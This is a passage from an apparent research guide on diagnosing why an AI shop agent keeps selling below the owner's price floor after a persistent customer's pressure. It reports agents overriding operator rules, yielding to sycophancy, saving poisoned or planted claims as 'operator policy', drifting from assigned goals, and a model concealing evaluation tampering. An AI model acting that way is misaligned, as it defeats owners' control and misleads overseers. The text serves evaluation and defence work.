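Models also give up correct answers more often when told that they wrote the opposing argument themselves. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers, then used the arguments to challenge the models in fresh sessions. On average, the models abandoned 48.7% of their correct answers when the prompt didn't say who had written the argument, and 55.7% when it said the model had written it in an earlier session. The rate rose for all seven models, for example by 0.9 percentage points for Gemma-4-26B, 7.0 for GPT-5.1 and 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B.

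The shop's agent might therefore defend the discount because the agent appears to have granted it. To test this, the experimenter copies Friday's messages into a document and shows it to fresh copies of the agent. The experimenter tells half of the copies that they wrote the shop's messages and the other half that a different agent did, then asks them all whether the shop should keep selling lamps to charities at $42, and why. Both groups see the messages in a document because messages left in the agent's own turns could still carry the internal mark that Li and colleagues found, however they are labeled.

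If the agent defends only the sale it believes it made, it is being consistent with its record, and its claim to care about charities is weak evidence of a new goal. If it defends a sale it believes someone else made equally strongly, a wish to be consistent doesn't explain the defense. The agent may hold the value, or the arguments in the document may have just persuaded it. Removing those arguments and leaving only the fact of the sale would help to distinguish these two explanations.

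How firmly the agent defends the discount is less informative. Wang and Koch tested eight models by arguing for a model's original answer after it had adopted a planted one. Seven models kept the planted answer in 26% to 47% of cases, and the eighth did so in 86%. For models with enough such cases, the way the prompt had introduced the planted answer made no clear difference. Wang and Koch compare this persistence to human commitment, but the prompt containing the counterargument also repeated the planted answer, so the models may have been responding to the same cue again.

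### Reasoning written before the decision

An explanation the agent gives after the sale may be made up. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and that text might show what led to the decision.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, looked for sycophancy in such reasoning. They asked five models questions about images and pressed a wrong answer on them in five ways, from flat assertion to appeals to authority. When the question and the pressure came in a single message, the reasoning gave way in between 17.9% of cases (Gemini 3 Flash) and 61.4% (Mistral Small 4). Flat assertion worked best overall, which fits Hu and Qu's finding that an answer can be influential without being attributed to a speaker.

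Islam and colleagues then gave the models back the reasoning they had written before anyone pressed them. On mathematical problems, this corrected 79.2% of the sycophantic answers, and the researchers conclude that the corrupted reasoning produces the wrong answer. But they used only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so the old reasoning could also have corrected the answers simply by giving the model the solution.

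The shop can also run the experiment in reverse, by pasting the agent's reasoning from Friday into a run without Dana. If the agent then sells for $42, its own reasoning is enough to produce the discount.

A more precise method finds the sentence at which a model gives in. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, used science questions that small models could answer, from users who had first described a personal stake in the topic and then suggested a wrong answer. He cut each piece of reasoning off at every sentence and had the model finish it 20 times:

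importance of a sentence = share correct when cut just before it − share correct when cut just after it

He called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance was at least 0.5. In the 8-billion-parameter model he examined most closely, 87% of the sycophantic answers had one, usually early in the reasoning.

The content of these sentences is a problem for the coding scheme above. Another model sorted them into types. The most common, at 41%, was false rationalization, meaning a plausible but wrong argument on the merits. Only 28% openly deferred to the user's suggestion or put supporting the user first. A coder looking for "the user asked" would therefore miss many cases in which the user's wishes were the cause, and might code some of them as "good policy".

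The evaluator can find the turning point in the shop by restarting Friday's reasoning after each sentence and counting how often the agent sells at $42. Repeating the count without Dana's pleading in the prompt would show whether the agent still reaches that point. Both tests require access to the full reasoning and the ability to restart the model partway through, which companies often don't offer for their closed models.

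Reasoning can also leave out the cause. Islam and colleagues cite earlier work in which reasoning models often failed to mention the cues that decided their answers, and were especially unreliable at mentioning sycophantic cues. Newer models may reveal even less, since AISI found them better at leaving out specified content when asked. Dana's disappointment may have decided the price even if Friday's reasoning discusses charities at length and never mentions it.

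### Looking for the cause inside the model

Researchers can read a model's activations instead of its written reasoning. They often use a linear probe, a simple classifier that looks for a direction in the activations separating two kinds of example. Duszenko's probes were 74–85% accurate at distinguishing sycophantic anchors from the sentences that commit a model to a correct answer, where guessing would be 50% accurate.

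Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviours: agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. They used arithmetic and simple facts that the models demonstrably knew. For each behaviour they computed a direction

*w* = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

and then added a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model was answering. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers of Qwen3-30B and nearly unrelated by layer 25. Strengthening one behaviour barely affected the others.

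The direction that separates sincere from sycophantic agreement may not help the shop owner. The two kinds of agreement differed only in whether the user's claim was true, so the direction may represent the model's recognition that a claim is false. "Charities should pay less" is neither true nor false, so a probe that relies on falsehood would have nothing to detect.

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* comes closer to Dana's case because it includes opinions. It counts a model as sycophantic if it starts out neutral and, after pushback, endorses the user's opinion as its own. Probes trained on factual cases and tested on opinions scored 0.91 in Gemma-3-12B but only 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Depending on the model, a probe that detects sycophancy about facts may therefore do little better than chance on an argument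 about fairness.

Even a perfect score would not answer the owner's question. The researchers had another model label each conversation by reading it, and their probes used the activations at the end of the reply. The probes recover whether the model gave in, which anyone could see from the text. A model that had come to share the user's opinion would get the same label as one that was only humouring the user.

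A probe for the shop would need training examples in which the cause of the discount is known. The experimenter could instruct some copies of the agent to help charities, tell others to keep one customer happy, and give the rest a false promise from the owner, then use the probe to check which group Friday's sale resembles. The probe might only learn to recognise the three instructions, the same weakness as in Jain's experiment with three kinds of agreement. It should therefore first be tested on whether it can identify the cause in runs with different wording, products and customers. Even if it passes, its result for Friday's sale should be given little weight unless the agent's spending on goodwill is consistent with it.

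## Testing whether the concession survives a reset

In most of the tests so far, the agent could still read Dana's messages. Owners who find an unexpected discount often do something quicker, which is to restart the agent and see whether the discount comes back. But people use the word "reset" for four different operations, and they leave the agent with different things to read:

| Operation | What the agent reads afterwards | What a surviving discount could mean |
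|---|---|---|
| Clear the conversation and the stored memory | The owner's instructions | Dana didn't cause it, or some text escaped the clear |
| Clear the conversation but keep the stored memory | The instructions and the agent's notes | The notes contain a reason for it |
| Compress the conversation into a summary | The instructions, the notes and the summary | The summary contains a reason for it, or has lost a rule |
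| Leave the conversation in place and restate the rule | Everything, including the reminder | The earlier text outweighs the reminder |

Compressing the conversation and restating the rule don't start the agent afresh, but owners use them for the same purpose.

### Clearing everything

Dana changed only the text the agent reads, so a full reset should restore Monday's behaviour whether the cause was goal change, sycophancy or exploitability. If the agent still gives the discount, the evaluator should look for text that the reset missed, such as a charity price the agent entered in the shop's price list. If there is none, Dana probably didn't cause the discount.

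*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) studies errors that persist although nobody argued for them. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, trivia questions and collected 81 that it answered wrongly both initially and when asked again. Starting a fresh chat corrected none of these errors, while stating the correct answer corrected 75–95% of them, depending on the wording. In replications with more questions and three other models, a fresh chat corrected at most 5%.

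The errors persisted after the reset because the model had made them before anyone pressed it, so clearing the chat had no persuasion to undo. Tran also mostly used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next word, so the same question in a fresh chat should usually get the same answer. The high repair rate doesn't show that the model recognised correct answers when it was given them, because in the full set of 200 questions, a plainly stated wrong answer turned 77 correct answers into wrong ones.

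Testing whether a concession persists requires a baseline from before the persuasion. Without one, an evaluator who first tests the shop's agent after Dana's week might see a discount survive a full clear and conclude that she had changed the agent for good, when it had been selling lamps at $42 all along. In the invented runs above, Monday's copy of the agent sold at $42 in 1 of 20 bare requests, so a single sale in 20 after a full clear would count as complete recovery.

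Tests of stored memory need a baseline too. *PersistBench* (2026) compares five models with and without a user's stored memories. Removing the memories made sycophancy much less common, but about 30% of responses still failed. Some of those failures may be false alarms, because the model that judged the responses was given the memories even when the model under test was not.

### Keeping the notes

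Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the best measurement of what notes carry across a reset in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*. They tested sixteen models in two agent frameworks, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In a five-turn chat, a user made a dubious claim, such as that discarding belongings is never the right way to tidy a room. The researchers then wiped the conversation, kept any notes the agent had chosen to write, and asked three neutral questions in a new session.

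Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs in which the agent had saved it, compared with 35.6% of runs in which it hadn't. The rate was higher for saved claims in all 32 combinations of model and framework. However, the agents chose what to save, and an agent already inclined to accept a claim may be more likely both to save it and to repeat it later, which could explain some of the gap. Comparing runs of the same task removes differences between claims, and the gap was still 28.4 percentage points.

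The newest models relied on claims less often. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. The latest generation of models still failed more often with a saved claim (40.8% of runs) than without one (16.8%).

Notes can also preserve claims from people who never talked to the agent. OpenClaw agents periodically check email, news feeds and other sources, by default in the same session as their conversations with the user. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had five such agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, read misleading posts on a copy of a social network. The posts recommended software with a known security flaw, praised a risky financial product or cited a paper that didn't exist. After the agents had done some unrelated work, the researchers started a new session and gave each agent a task where the false information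 mattered.

| Request before the session ended | Runs that saved the false information | Runs misled in the new session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| A casual hint to jot down anything interesting | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| An instruction to review the session and save useful findings | 91.1% | 75.6% |

Access to web search reduced the highest rate of misled runs from 75.6% to 42.2%. When the misleading post was one of twenty in a feed, the agents saved it in at most 28.9% of runs and later misled the user in at most 17.8%. Each percentage seems to come from only 45 runs, and OpenClaw's developers have since changed how it stores background checks.

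These agents were still trying to give their users good advice, so what survived the reset was a false belief. A concession that survives a reset with memory kept is therefore not, by itself, a sign of goal change. The experiment also shows that ending each session of the shop test by telling the agent to save what it has learned may create the persistence the test is meant to measure. An experimenter who makes this request has to make it in the same words after the neutral conversation too.

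### What gets written down

In Mao's experiment, the way a user presented a claim strongly affected whether the agent saved it. Hermes-Agent saved 74% of claims presented as signed notes and 23% of those presented as opinions. Spreading a claim over several turns barely changed how often agents saved it, though it slightly increased their later reliance on it. Dana might therefore achieve more by calling her discount "the procedure for charity orders" than by repeating for four days that it would be fair.

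Agents also alter claims as they write them down. In 38.8% of runs, the saved version had more authority than the user had given it, for example because it recorded an opinion as a fact or a standing procedure. In 25.0%, it no longer mentioned who had made the claim. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) found that three memory systems made models up to 40% more sycophantic than reading the conversation itself did. Its error analysis attributes this mainly to the step that extracts memories, which keeps snippets of what the user said and drops the context that corrected them. In the shop, the saved memory could keep "charities should pay close to cost" and lose four days of well-argued refusals.

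One remedy is to make saving a separate decision. In *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system called CORE that saves each new piece of evidence about a user to a lasting record, defers it or ignores it. They tested it with PERSIST, a stress test in which the conversation first establishes a user's preferences, then introduces ambiguous or passing hints, and finally applies six kinds of social influence, including authority, urgency, emotional appeals and pressure from the relationship.

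CORE's drift score, which measures how far its record moves from the established preferences, was 10.1, against 12.6 for the best competing method. Without the separate decision about saving, CORE's score rose to 15.4. CORE wrongly saved contradictory evidence in 11.6% of cases when it already had an established preference, and in 20.9% when the pressure came first. So the shop's agent should spend some time selling lamps under the owner's rule before a simulated Dana writes, or the test will measure how easily a new agent is swayed.

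PERSIST is only a partial model of the shop. All the methods compared on it ran on a three-billion-parameter model. The record it protects contains the user's own preferences, which the user is entitled to change, so a good system should give way once the change is clear. Dana has no right to change the price floor, however clearly she asks.

### Reading the note

Suppose the evaluator clears Dana's conversation, keeps the notes, and finds that the agent sells a lamp for $42 to the next charity that asks. The obvious next step is to compare the agent's files with Monday's copies and read every line that has changed. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent's memory as its beliefs, experience, commitments and goals, and a stored discount could be a belief, a commitment or a goal:

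| Note | What it is | Who should get the discount | What should end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The owner promised charities a discount" | A mistaken record | Any charity | Proof that the owner promised nothing |
| "I told Dana she can have another lamp at $42" | A remembered promise | Dana | Dana accepts that the offer has lapsed |
| "Help charities get affordable lighting" | A changed aim | Any charity, on other products too | Rewriting the note |

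A mistaken record points to exploitability, and a changed aim points to goal change. A promise is harder to classify because the agent may have made it to please Dana, but keeping it could also serve the owner, who doesn't want a reputation for breaking promises. To test whether the promise is the reason for the concession, the evaluator can have Dana write that she no longer expects the price. If the agent still offers her that price, the promise wasn't the reason.

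Real notes rarely make clear why the agent conceded. "Desk lamps, charities: $42" could record a policy the agent believes in, a promise it has applied too broadly or a price it now favours. As *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out, if a note is stored without its source, a later check can examine only the note's contents, not the evidence behind it. The evaluator should therefore save the conversation before clearing it and find the message that came just before the agent wrote the note.

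A discount that spreads to new customers may also come from a carelessly worded note. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested six frontier models and found that agents can apply memories of harmless requests too broadly. After users had asked agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores, the agents also skipped it in simulated high-stakes tasks. Agents could overgeneralise when writing the note or when acting on it. The shop therefore needs a control in which the owner approves one $42 sale of a scratched lamp. If the agent later sells undamaged lamps at that price, it has overgeneralised without any persuasion, and a spreading discount is weak evidence of a new aim.

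### Deleting it and changing its label

Deleting the note shows whether the discount depends on it. The evaluator should edit the file directly, because asking the agent to do it is unreliable. When Mao and colleagues had a user spend two turns asking the agent to correct or delete a saved claim, later failures fell to the level of runs that had saved nothing, but about three-quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. The agents may have written the correction beside the claim. That could be enough for an owner, but it is a poor test of deletion because the agent still reads the claim, along with a warning.

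A deletion can also miss copies. In *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026), simulated office assistants read documents containing false payment details and other planted items over 60 sessions. After Motwani withdrew the documents, each undefended model still had between 67% and 93% of the planted items it had saved in memory, because the notes didn't record where they came from. When the software had tracked sources, none of the planted items remained.

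If the agent stops giving the discount when the note is deleted, the evaluator knows where the discount was stored but not why the agent acted on it, because deletion has the same effect whether the note held a false record, a promise or an aim. A more informative test keeps the note's wording the same and changes a separate source field, which reads "a customer asked" in some runs and "operator policy" in others.

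An agent that gives the discount whether the note is labelled "operator policy" or attributed to a customer is pursuing the discount without the owner's authority, as goal change predicts. An agent that stops giving it after learning that a customer suggested it was probably trying to follow the owner and had mistaken the source. This holds even if the note is worded as an aim, because an agent that gives up an aim once it knows who suggested it wasn't pursuing that aim for its own sake. The "operator policy" label is false, so an agent that gives the discount only under that label shows only that it obeys what it takes to be the owner's policy.

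Some models ignore such labels. Motwani ran the same workload with and without labels that marked notes from outside documents as untrusted:

| Model | Planted items that caused a wrong action, no labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% |

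Untrusted notes also expired after 20 sessions, which may explain part of the drop. But the models clearly differed in their individual choices. When a request required an action and only untrusted notes were available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku used them in none of 566 cases, while Llama used them in 347 of 349. If the shop's agent resembled Llama, a discount that survived the "customer" label would not be evidence about its goals. The evaluator can check for this by relabelling an unrelated note, such as one about which courier to use.

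The test should also involve a real decision to sell. With labels visible, Sonnet used untrusted notes for 74 of 156 drafts but for none of the requests that required action. An agent might therefore put $42 in a draft quotation and still refuse the sale.

Here is how the steps might turn out in 20 runs each, when a new charity asks once for a lamp at $42 and the note reads "Desk lamps, charities: $42":

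| Stored memory | Sales at $42 |
|---|---|
| All notes kept | 14 |
| A note about delivery times deleted | 14 |
| The discount note deleted | 2 |
| The discount note labelled "a customer asked" | 3 |
| The discount note labelled "operator policy" | 19 |

These results would mean that the discount persists through the note and that the agent follows the note because it mistakes it for the owner's policy, which is exploitability. If there were 13 sales under the "customer" label and the agent respected labels on other notes, goal change would be the better explanation.

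### Compressing the conversation

Many long-running agents never get a clean restart. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the software has a model summarise it and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. The agent's behaviour after compaction is a poor test of whether Dana persuaded it, because the summary can omit the owner's rules as well as Dana's arguments.

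Summaries seem especially likely to drop rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined real sessions between users and coding agents and found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Scores on benchmark tasks barely changed, so an owner who tracked only sales might not notice the missing rules. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary omitted a user's constraint and recast the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

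The software normally sends the owner's standing instructions again in full, so the price floor should be safe. But a remark the owner made on Wednesday, such as "no exceptions for charities", may exist only in the conversation. If the agent starts giving discounts after compaction, the evaluator should check whether the summary still contains that remark before blaming Dana. Restoring the remark and rerunning the next sale would show whether its loss caused the discounts.

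### Restating the rule

An owner can also repeat the instruction without resetting the conversation, as the owner of the agent Ash did in *Agents of Chaos*. If the rule's influence had merely faded, a reminder should be enough to restore it. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B began to exceed a word limit as conflicting style requests accumulated, then complied again as soon as it was reminded of the limit.

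The wording of the reminder matters. In simulated conversations, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared ways of keeping a model in an assigned role. Repeating the whole description or asking the model to reflect on it slowed the model's drift from the role by 22–38%, while an instruction about the specific behaviour that had slipped slowed it by 87%. A reminder such as "No lamp for less than $50, including to charities" would therefore probably work better than repeating the shop's full instructions.

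Immediate obedience is weak evidence, because a sycophantic agent and a deceived one may both comply. The evaluator learns more by having the owner restate the rule once and leave, then having Dana return and ask again without any new claims. A sycophantic agent should yield to her again, while an agent whose goal has changed might look for another way to help charities, such as free delivery.

### Measuring drift against a baseline

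In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) introduced a way to measure how agents depart from an instruction while the whole conversation stays in place. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context, told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise emissions. News stories and emails from stakeholders then pushed it toward the opposite goal without ordering it to switch. These messages worked best when they appealed to the model's training to be helpful, harmless and honest, much as Dana appeals to fairness.

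The researchers compared each run with a baseline run that had the same goal but no pressure:

drift = max(0, *φ*_b − *φ*_e)

Here *φ* is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its assigned goal, in the baseline run (b) or the run under pressure (e). If the agent invests 80% that way without pressure and 60% with it, drift is 0.2. The baseline prevents ordinary bad investing from counting as drift. But the formula sets negative differences to zero before averaging, so random variation alone produces a score above zero. For the shop, it would be better to keep the negative values.

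When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Calling the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" in the prompt nearly eliminated the drift.

That prompt was less effective in another version, where the agent pursued profits as a temporary step and then had to return to cutting emissions. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, more through inaction than action. When there was no outside pressure, for example, Claude 3.5 Haiku put almost all its new money into the right stocks, but the longer it had pursued profits, the more of its old stocks it kept. The shop's agent could refuse new discounts after a reminder but leave a $42 charity price on the website, so the owner should also check for earlier changes it hasn't undone.

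To find what causes drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with one repeated token of the same total length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random text, drift rose. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. However, an agent that copies nonsense and stops trading gets a high drift score without having adopted another goal.

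None of these scores measures goal change in the sense used here. An email from a pension trustee may look like a legitimate instruction from the fund, so an agent that follows it may still be trying to do what the operator wants.

### Drift without a persuader

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same simulation and found that newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. GPT-4o-mini drifted, while seven newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift over 30 steps. In a second test, the newer models took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

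All the models in this handover took over from a single run by GPT-4o-mini, and the pressure continued afterwards. Unclear instructions also caused some of the apparent drift. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the agent had to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. In a simulated emergency room, where agents ranked patients, most models recovered after a handover. The newest models in the study are from 2025, so later ones may do better.

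A third experiment changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps, without announcing the change, and left the rest of the conversation in place. The GPT and Gemini models followed the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stayed with the old one, although a reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched. An owner who corrects the instructions file mid-conversation without telling the agent therefore can't assume that the agent will follow the correction.

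Inherited drift matters because the new model can continue a concession it never made. To test for this, the shop can give a fresh copy of the agent a log of ten lamp sales to charities at $42, without Dana's messages or any reasons for the price. Another copy gets the same log with prices of $60. A charity then asks each copy for a lamp. If the $42 log produces as many discounts as Dana's full conversation, the record of past sales is enough to sustain the discount. The shop can then have a charity ask about an office chair, which Dana never mentioned. A discount on the chair would suggest that the agent wants charities to pay less, since the log has no discounted chair price to copy.

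## Combining the results into a diagnosis

No single test can tell all three causes apart. If the agent still sells at $42 after someone corrects Dana's lies, its goal may have changed or it may be pleasing her. If it stops when she leaves, it may have been pleasing her, or it may have given the discount only because it expected her order. *Model Incrimination*, an investigation of why models misbehave, also had no way to look up a model's true motive, so its standard of evidence was agreement between independent experiments.

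### What to test first

Before testing anything, the owner should save the transcript, the agent's files and the complete prompts. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the same kind of investigation, warns that even this may not be enough to reproduce an incident if the agent was dealing with live outside services. The tests then run roughly from cheap to expensive:

| Test | Work involved | Result that justifies stopping |
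|---|---|---|
| Read the prompt behind the sale | Minutes | The owner's rule was missing, and restoring it ends the sales |
| Bare request and neutral control | Short automated runs | The agent sells as often without persuasion |
| Correct the lies, and separately an irrelevant detail | Reruns of a saved conversation | Only correcting the lies ends the discount: exploitability |
| Private probe and different customer | Reruns with new endings | With the lies corrected, the discount ends whenever Dana is absent: sycophancy |
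| Delete and relabel the notes | New sessions | The discount depends on the "operator policy" label: the agent mistakes its note for the owner's rule |
| Opposite pressure, goodwill money, unattended work | New scripts and days of simulated trade | With the lies corrected, the agent favours charities unasked: goal change |

When a cheap test often misses its target, a negative result is a poor reason to stop investigating. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that when a negative first test ends the investigation, the patients it misses never get the better second test. Five neutral conversations could mislead the owner in the same way if the agent happened to sell at low prices in most of them.

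According to *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB*, another test is useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the threshold for treatment. By the same rule, the shop would stop testing when no possible result would change the repair.

### A worked example

Suppose the owner finds that sales at $42 fall when Dana leaves and that they continue after someone corrects her lies. The likelihoods below are invented. Each is the probability of a result if the explanation at the top of the column is true.

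| | Goal change | Sycophancy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales fall when Dana leaves | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Sales continue after the correction | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Probability, from equal priors | 13% | 82% | 5% |

With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives each explanation's probability as its product divided by the sum of the products, 0.60. Dana's absence separates goal change from sycophancy, since the correction result alone would have put goal change only slightly ahead, at 50% to 44%.

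Now suppose a full reset restores the $50 floor, which had a probability of 0.95 under all three explanations. Every product shrinks by the same factor, so the percentages don't change. Intelligence analysts use a technique called the analysis of competing hypotheses to avoid treating evidence like this as support for one explanation. They rate each piece of evidence against every hypothesis and weigh it by how well it distinguishes between the hypotheses (Dhami et al., 2019).

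Whether to run another test depends on what the owner would do with the result. Suppose the test is whether the agent spends goodwill money mainly on charities, and the probability that it does is 0.7 under goal change, 0.2 under sycophancy and 0.3 under exploitability. If it did, the probability of sycophancy would drop from 82% to 60%. An owner who wants 70% confidence in sycophancy before rebuilding the pricing system should therefore consider running the test, while one who would rebuild at 50% can skip it because either result would leave the probability above that threshold.

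### If the likelihoods are wrong

The 82% depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured, so the owner should change them and see what happens:

| Assumption | Goal change | Sycophancy | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 13% | 82% | 5% |
| Corrections often fail to convince: under exploitability, sales continue with probability 0.5 | 11% | 68% | 21% |
| Absence separates the causes poorly: sales fall with probability 0.3 under goal change and 0.5 under sycophancy | 39% | 56% | 5% |
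| A mixture of sycophancy and exploitability is a fourth candidate, with probability 0.6 for each result | 8% | 51% | 3% (mixture 38%) |

The diagnosis also depends on how likely the owner thought each explanation was before seeing the results. The two results are about six times as likely under sycophancy as under goal change, so an owner who initially thought goal change was six times as likely as sycophancy would now consider them about equally likely.

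Measuring the likelihoods would be better. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) checks its method on two samples of the same model, where it should find no difference, and on cases with a known difference. The shop could run both tests on every copy of the agent that would be used to train a probe. The cause of each copy's behavior is known because the experimenter instructed or deceived it, so the results would show how often each cause produces each result. The measured likelihoods would probably be too extreme, since an agent under direct instructions is likely to be more consistent than one that drifted.

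### When tests share a flaw

Multiplying likelihoods assumes that, under any given explanation, knowing one result doesn't help predict the other. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a Bayesian assessment of AI consciousness, compares ignoring dependence between results to buying the same newspaper twice and counting its story as two pieces of evidence. If the owner adds a second absence test with the same likelihoods as the first, multiplying raises the probability of sycophancy from 82% to 95%. But if the agent saw through both tests for the same reason, the second adds no evidence and the probability should stay at 82%.

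In a medical example from Fanshawe and colleagues, a stool test detected nine of ten bowel cancers. If a repeat test were independent of the first, the two together should have detected 99%, but the repeat missed the same patient and the figure stayed at 90%. Ten patients is a tiny sample, but the example shows how repeating a test can fail to improve detection when both tests make the same error.

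When the dependence between the two test results is unknown, the recommended approach is to try the whole range of possible values. Under sycophancy, each result has probability 0.7, so both must occur together at least 40% of the time (0.7 + 0.7 − 1). Under each of the other explanations, one of the results has probability 0.1, so both can occur together at most 10% of the time. The probability of sycophancy is therefore at least 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 67%, however the two tests are related. Wrong likelihoods are a bigger danger to the diagnosis than unknown dependence.

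### How many runs

The calculation also takes "sales fall" as a fact, when it is an estimate from a limited number of runs. Suppose the true rate of sales at $42 is 40% with Dana present and 20% without her. The formula in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, reduces to this when every run is separate:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *n* is the number of runs per arm, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (the test's power). The formula gives 79 runs per arm. A common variant that pools the two rates when setting the false-alarm limit gives 82. With 20 runs per arm, the owner would detect the fall less than a third of the time.

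Finding no fall in sales is weak evidence that sales continued. If the agent sells in 40% of 82 runs before the correction and 40% of 82 runs after it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about -15 to +15 percentage points. The owner should decide in advance how small a change counts as no change.

The number rises when runs share a conversation. If the experimenter draws *m* prices from each simulated conversation, the required number of runs is multiplied by

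1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that lies between conversations rather than within them. With ten prices per conversation and *ρ* = 0.5, the multiplier is 5.5, and 82 runs become 451. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) ran into this with 36 coding tasks and 13 repeats of each. The multiplier came to between 2.4 and 12.4, depending on the model and the outcome, and the analysis had to treat the tasks as the sample.

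Serving twenty customers in one long run doesn't give twenty independent observations. In *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychology experiments, agents that had their past actions in context readily settled into repeating the same policy.

All the runs in Dana's arm also use the same thirty messages, so the owner may learn a lot about Dana from eighty-two runs but very little about persistent customers in general. To learn about customers in general, the owner needs many different scripts, each run in both arms so that the comparison is within a script. Miller calls the gain in precision from such pairing "free". He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since that changes the behaviour under study and can make the differences between questions larger.

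### Mixed and successive causes

The calculation above using Bayes' rule treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but several can be true at once. In *why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson had the open model Kimi K2.5 polish a company's funding pitch. The model discovered that the company's main client was using the product to monitor an ethnic minority, and it disclosed this to investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content cut the rate to 35%, and only removing several factors together cut it to about 3%.

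Some causes showed their full effect only after others were removed. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden lowered the rate by 6 points on its own, but by 16 points once other reasons for disclosure were gone. Testing one factor at a time can therefore miss a factor that matters.

The shop should test its two main suspects in combination. The invented runs from earlier sections already fill the table:

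| Share of runs at $42 | Dana will see the price | Dana won't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in place | 80% | 45% |
| Lies corrected | 50% | 20% |

Correcting the lies lowers the rate of sales by 25 to 30 points and hiding the price lowers it by 30 to 35, so deception and a wish to please both seem to contribute. The remaining 20% is close to the 15% that followed a neutral conversation in private, which leaves little for goal change to explain. The method in the worked example would have recorded this case only as "sales continue after the correction", omitting that the correction also reduced them.

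Causes can also follow one another. The agent might sell the lamp on Friday to please Dana, write "charities: $42" in its notes, and make Monday's sale after mistaking the note for the owner's policy. Friday's sale would then be sycophancy and Monday's exploitability. Results from Mao and colleagues fit this sequence. Agents that agreed to remember or apply a user's claim wrote it down in 68.6% of runs. Later answers relied on the claim in 69.5% of runs where the agent had agreed, compared with 21.6% where it had challenged the claim. Some of that gap may only reflect which claims the agents found plausible.

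An agent may also follow a note because the agent appears to have written it. Aditya and Gerson gave DeepSeek R1 a note admitting that someone had made an evaluation too easy in order to keep models out of autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 concealed the tampering in 46.9% of runs if the note was attributed to a "previous instance" of itself, and in 7.4% if it was attributed to a whistleblowing employee. Changing the note's stated author affected other models much less.

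A diagnosis should therefore state when in the agent's history it applies. The evaluator should test one copy of the agent from just before the first cheap sale and another from after it wrote the note. If Dana's absence changes the price the earlier copy offers, and relabelling the note changes the price the later copy offers, the cause has shifted.

### Reporting an undecided case

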